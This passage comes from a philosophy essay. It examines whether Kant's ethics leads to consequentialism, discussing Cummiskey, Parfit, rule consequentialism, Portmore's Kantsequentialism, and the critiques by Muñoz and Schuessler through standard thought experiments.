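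Cummiskey supports his argument with the case of a driver who has an accident at night on a minor road. Two of her passengers are badly hurt, and she cannot telephone for help. The owner of a house about a kilometre away refuses to drive them to hospital. Cummiskey thinks it is obvious that she should steal the owner's car if there is no other way to save them.

Most people will agree with him, but Kant probably would not. Kant considers a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself, and says that although no court could usefully punish the man, necessity cannot make a wrong act lawful (6:235–236). The car case is good evidence that Kant was too strict about property, but weaker evidence that he was too strict about killing, because the owner loses only the use of a car for one night and has refused help he ought to give. Ross, who allowed one duty to outweigh another,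 could approve of the theft and still forbid Ann to kill Carl.

Cummiskey denies that Ann would be treating Carl *merely* as a means. He points out that Kant allows people to use force in self-defence and punishment, so whether acting against someone's will is disrespectful depends on the reason. If a principle that every rational person must accept requires the sacrifice, then Carl must accept it too. This argument again departs from Kant's text, since Kant justifies force as a way of stopping someone from hindering another person's freedom, and Carl is not hindering anybody's.

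### Whether the Kantian replies answer Cummiskey

Kantians usually attack the claim that people should promote whatever has unconditional value. Kant distinguishes an end that we bring about from an end that already exists, and says we should think of the second kind only negatively, as something we must never act against (4:437). A rational being is an end of this second kind. We can act for her sake, by feeding her or telling her the truth, but she is not a quantity for us to increase.

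Cummiskey departs most clearly from Kant's text here. But Kant also says that people who merely leave one another alone agree only negatively with humanity as an end in itself, and that they must also further one another's ends (4:430). So Cummiskey can ask what people should do when they cannot help some without acting against others. Kant answers that perfect duties limit imperfect ones. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, replies that this is "exactly what needs to be shown and not just assumed".

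A related reply is that a person's dignity has no equivalent (4:434), so five people cannot take Carl's place. Cummiskey can instead read Kant's remark as meaning that no amount of anything with a price is worth as much as a person. Kant's examples give this reading some support, because he contrasts dignity with skill, diligence, wit and imagination (4:435), not with other people. Even if Kant did mean that one person can never replace another, that would be as true of each of the five as it is of Carl.

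Dean (2000), in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, objects that Cummiskey relies on an idea of value that is foreign to Kant. Cummiskey first identifies what is valuable and then works out what rational people should do about it. Kant thinks the moral law comes first and determines what is good (5:62–63). Dean is right about Kant, but Cummiskey can adapt to the point. He accepts that moral ends must come out of correct moral reasoning, and points out that Kant's own reasoning produces one, the happiness of others. This leaves open whether people should pursue such ends as effectively as they can.

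In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard rejects the idea that the function of an action is to produce something. She thinks that an action consists of doing something for a purpose, and that we have to judge the act and its purpose together. "Lying to get money" may be a bad reason for acting even if the money does a great deal of good. If she is right, deontologists do not owe consequentialists a special explanation for refusing to produce the best result.

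Cummiskey accepts most of this but does not think it excludes consequentialism. The question is still which reasons are good ones, and he sees no contradiction in willing that everyone act to promote the good, since there would be more good if everyone did. He is probably right that a consequentialist maxim passes the universal law test, but this shows at most that the test permits people to act on it, not that they must or that the humanity formula would also permit it.

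Railton, in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*, doubts that appealing to respect for persons can settle any fundamental dispute between deontologists and consequentialists. Deontologists think respect means not using people in certain ways, while consequentialists think it means giving everyone's good an equal claim on us. The Kantian replies mostly restate this disagreement when the question is whether Ann may kill Carl. But they succeed against Cummiskey's claim that Kant's principles *lead to* consequentialism. If a person can accept that Carl has unconditional value and consistently conclude that she must not act against him, then the duty to promote such value needs its own argument. A Kantian who wants to show that Ann must not kill Carl also needs a further argument, such as that people have the main say over what others do to their bodies.

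### Parfit and the principles everyone could will

Cummiskey (2008), in *Dignity, Contractualism and Consequentialism*, says that the most familiar accounts of respect are contractualist and make some form of consent or agreement the crucial thing. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that this approach leads to rule consequentialism. In outline, he reasons as follows:

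1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
4. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose these principles.
5. Nobody's personal reasons are strong enough to make that choice irrational.
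6. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
7. So everyone ought to follow the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.

The lifeboat case shows how the fifth and sixth steps work. Under a rule of saving the larger group, the swimmer who is alone will drown. Parfit thinks she could rationally choose to save her own life, but could also rationally choose to give it up so that five strangers live. The five would have neither a personal nor an impartial reason to prefer a rule under which they all drown and one stranger survives. So the rule of saving the larger group is the only one that all six could rationally choose.

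This is persuasive when the others stand to lose as much as the lone swimmer. It is less persuasive when a rule would require someone to die so that thousands of people could each live a slightly better life. If such a rule would make things go best, Parfit has to say that she could rationally choose it, and many people will doubt that she could.

Parfit knew that he was revising Kant. Kant asks whether the person acting can will her own maxim as a universal law, whereas Parfit gives up maxims and asks which principles everyone could will. He also judges whether the willing is rational by people's reasons for wanting one outcome or another, where Kant looks for a contradiction in the will. When people choose principles, Parfit does not let them appeal to the wrongness of the acts those principles would permit, because his formula is supposed to explain what makes acts wrong. That leaves them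 to consider mostly how things would turn out, for themselves and for everyone, so it is not very surprising that they choose principles that make things turn out well.

Sticker explains that Parfit wanted the best moral theories to agree because he feared that otherwise people could speak only of what is right according to one theory or another. He therefore combined Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism in what he called the Triple Theory. Most Kantians were sceptical. Sticker points out that even theories that recommend the same actions can differ on why people should take them. Kant thinks the authority of moral duties does not depend on circumstances or on any calculation of outcomes.

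### Rules and two levels of thinking

Parfit's conclusion does not obviously permit Ann to kill Carl. If everyone accepted a principle that let surgeons kill one patient to save five, people would be afraid to go to hospital, and some surgeons would misjudge the benefits. Things may go better if everyone accepts a firm rule against killing the innocent. Rule consequentialists defend many constraints this way, including those that some pacifists accept.

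The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule consequentialists of rule-worship. Suppose Ann knows that killing Carl will save five people and have no other important effects. If the point of the rule against killing is to do good, Smart would ask, why should Ann keep it when she is certain that breaking it would do more good? Rule consequentialists could add an exception, "unless killing would do more good". But if they add such an exception wherever it would help, their rules will require the same acts as act consequentialism.

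Rule consequentialists can reply that people cannot learn or safely apply a rule with so many exceptions. That is a good reason to teach a simple rule, but Smart was asking about someone who already knows that the case is exceptional. Brad Hooker instead replies that keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good is not inconsistent, because he does not derive rule consequentialism from a duty to do as much good as possible. According to Saja, Hooker defends the theory by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and considered judgements until they fit together.

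This answers the charge of inconsistency. It also gives up the simplest reason for being a consequentialist, the thought that it can't be wrong to do what is best. And the explanation of the constraint still seems to leave Carl out. Rule consequentialists say that Ann must not kill him because of what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a different rule. If people became much better at predicting consequences and much less fearful, killing him might, on their view, no longer be wrong.

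Hare preferred a two-level theory. In everyday life, people should follow firm principles and feel guilty if they break them. When they can reflect calmly, they should use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to adopt. Bernard Williams objected that principles would lose their force if people saw them as mere instruments. Hare answered that anyone who has tried to live a good life knows this is untrue. A person can treat honesty as something she would never give up and still think it takes further argument to show that honesty is a virtue.

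Hare seems right that people can manage this at least some of the time. He also avoids the charge of rule-worship, because he claims that someone who feels free to break the rule will usually do worse, not that keeping it is right when breaking it would do more good. So he cannot say that Ann would be wrong to kill Carl, since the example leaves no room for a mistake. He can say only that a person of good character would find it very hard to do, and that people should distrust their moral reactions to such unusual cases. Timmermann adds that Kant would reject the two levels, because he expects people to use the supreme principle of morality in their ordinary judgements.

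### Portmore's Kantsequentialism

Other consequentialists try to make the constraint hold in Ann's case by letting each person rank outcomes from her own position. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, holds that an act is permissible if and only if the agent has no alternative whose prospect she ought to prefer. An act's prospect is the set of ways the world might turn out if she did it, each with its probability, and these include the act itself. Different people may have to prefer different prospects.

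Portmore calls his version Kantsequentialism. When Ann can stop Ben from killing two people only by killing one, it applies like this:

1. People are ends in themselves, and Ann owes them respect.
2. So she ought to make it one of her ends not to treat anyone merely as a means.
3. This end generally has priority over her other ends, including the end that there be fewer killings.
4. So she ought to prefer the prospect in which she kills nobody and Ben kills two people to the one in which she kills one.
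5. So it is wrong for her to kill.

If their positions were reversed, Ben ought to prefer that he kill nobody, even though Ann would then kill two.

The priority has limits, so Ann may commit one murder to prevent hundreds by other people, or perhaps dozens of her own. Portmore openly disagrees with Kant on this. He accepts that people have unconditional value and deserve respect, but rejects the claim that nothing could outweigh their worth, because that would make it wrong to use one person merely as a means even to save billions.

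Critics have said that a view like this makes Ann too concerned with keeping her own hands clean. Portmore replies with an example. You have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. One dose is enough to kill. You now find two doses of the antidote, which will save either Valentino or the other two. If you cared most about not being a murderer, you would save Valentino. Portmore says you should save Vladimir and Vasily, because you have already treated Valentino merely as a means and nothing you do now can change that.

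He deals with Ann's five traps the same way. By setting them she has already treated five people merely as means, and killing Carl would add a sixth. This account works better than giving extra weight to every death Ann causes, and it doesn't require the value of an outcome to change from one day to the next.

Another of his cases is less convincing. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but he can help only Mark or both Bill and Frank. Most people think he should break his promise to Mark. But if his promise to Mark were the only one he had made, they do not think he should break it so that David could keep two promises. Portmore concludes that the constraint rests on Joe's special responsibility for what he himself does, rather than on Mark's rights. However, in the first situation Joe will break a promise whatever he does, just as Foot's tram driver will kill someone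 on either track, while in the second he can keep his only promise. A deontologist who starts from Mark's rights can therefore explain both answers.

Portmore's best argument is that his theory is simpler than its rivals. Most people think someone may break a promise to help a friend move if doing so would save a stranger's leg, or stop a thousand other people from breaking similar promises. A deontologist who treats the duty to keep promises as a strict limit has to write every such exception into it. Portmore needs only a list of ends and some idea of how much each matters, though working out how much each matters looks no easier than listing exceptions.

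The theory also may not be consequentialist. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a post for the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Portmore says that an act is ultimately right because no alternative has a higher-ranking outcome, but that respecting people ranks highest because they are ends in themselves and others owe them respect. Many deontologists would give the same reason for respecting people without ranking outcomes. If consequentialists believe that only the goodness of results makes acts right, Portmore is not clearly one of them, because he ranks outcomes by what a person ought to prefer and thinks that people sometimes ought to prefer a worse outcome.

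### What remains of the case for consequentialism

In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) argues that people who rewrite constraints in this way lose their reason for being consequentialists. They find consequentialism attractive because of the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best outcome. Muñoz thinks this idea is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. Beliefs, by comparison, are supposed to fit the facts. If a despot offers someone a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the good she could do with the money does not make the belief reasonable. If some actions are also responses to facts, such as the fact that someone made a promise or has a right, it may be wrong to do what has the best results.

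He argues that anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die has already accepted this. Two stories involve a villain who can make people vanish for ever just by willing it. In the first, five people are about to vanish, and the villain saves them by making a sixth person vanish. In the second, all six are about to vanish, and the villain can save either the five or the one. He saves the five. Both stories end with five people alive and one gone, so if acting were only producing outcomes, the two acts would not differ. But most people think the villain kills someone in the first story and lets someone die in the second.

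A consequentialist could say that the outcomes differ because only one contains a killing. Muñoz replies that this assumes the difference it is supposed to explain. The consequentialist could also point out that the sixth person was safe beforehand in only one of the stories, but then she is counting the situation as a reason, in addition to the results, as deontologists do.

This is a strong objection to anyone who adopts a theory like Portmore's because she cannot believe that doing what is best could be wrong. It does not show that the theory is false, and Muñoz leaves room for other arguments in its favour. Portmore offers several, including its simplicity. He also argues that it copes better when there is no fact about whether someone has broken a duty. Suppose Lupe was borderline too drunk to make a promise when she said she would vote for a certain candidate. A strict rule against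 breaking promises gives her no definite answer, whereas Portmore can ask how much it matters for it to be definite that she has not broken one.

### Separate accounts

Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, thinks that deontologists should reject Portmore's approach. It is unclear what it means for an outcome to be good *relative to Ann*. It cannot mean that the outcome is good for her, since doing one's duty is often unpleasant and requires sacrifice. Nor can it mean that she happens to value it, because the duty not to kill binds her whatever she values. Some defenders answer that "good relative to a person" is a theoretical term like "electron", which gets its meaning from its role in a theory. Schuessler objects that a theory can give all the right answers for the wrong reasons, as Ptolemy's astronomy did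 when it accurately predicted where the planets would appear.

In his view, deontologists do not think that Ann's truthfulness is worth more than Ben's. They think that Ann is responsible for hers and Ben for his. He compares them to managers in a firm who each look after one client's account. All the money belongs to the firm, but no manager may run up losses on her own account to prevent larger losses on a colleague's. If each killing counts as a loss of one, the choice between killing one person and letting Ben kill two looks like this:

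| | Ann kills one person | Ann refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's account | −1 | 0 |
| Ben's account | 0 | −2 |
| One account shared by everyone | −1 | −2 |

Consequentialists tell Ann to kill because they consider what everyone does, whereas deontologists tell her to refuse because they consider only what she does. She must still warn Ben and try to talk him out of killing, and she is responsible if she doesn't, but she is not responsible for his killings.

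This account describes what many deontologists believe better than an appeal to a special kind of value does, but it is less clear that it justifies the constraint. Schuessler says that Ann is not accountable for failing to prevent a wrong if she could have prevented it only by breaking a strict prohibition. But we can apply this only if we already know that the prohibition holds even when breaking it would prevent two killings. Kant's rule of imputation had the same weakness.

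Schuessler answers that separate accounts form the best system because they best express and protect human freedom and dignity. He thinks people make fewer mistakes under such a system, and that it also has value in itself because it treats people as separate and responsible for their own lives. A consequentialist will ask why a system in which Ben kills two people protects dignity better than one in which Ann kills one. Schuessler assumes that breaking the system's rules could never make the world morally better overall, but consequentialists have no reason to accept that.
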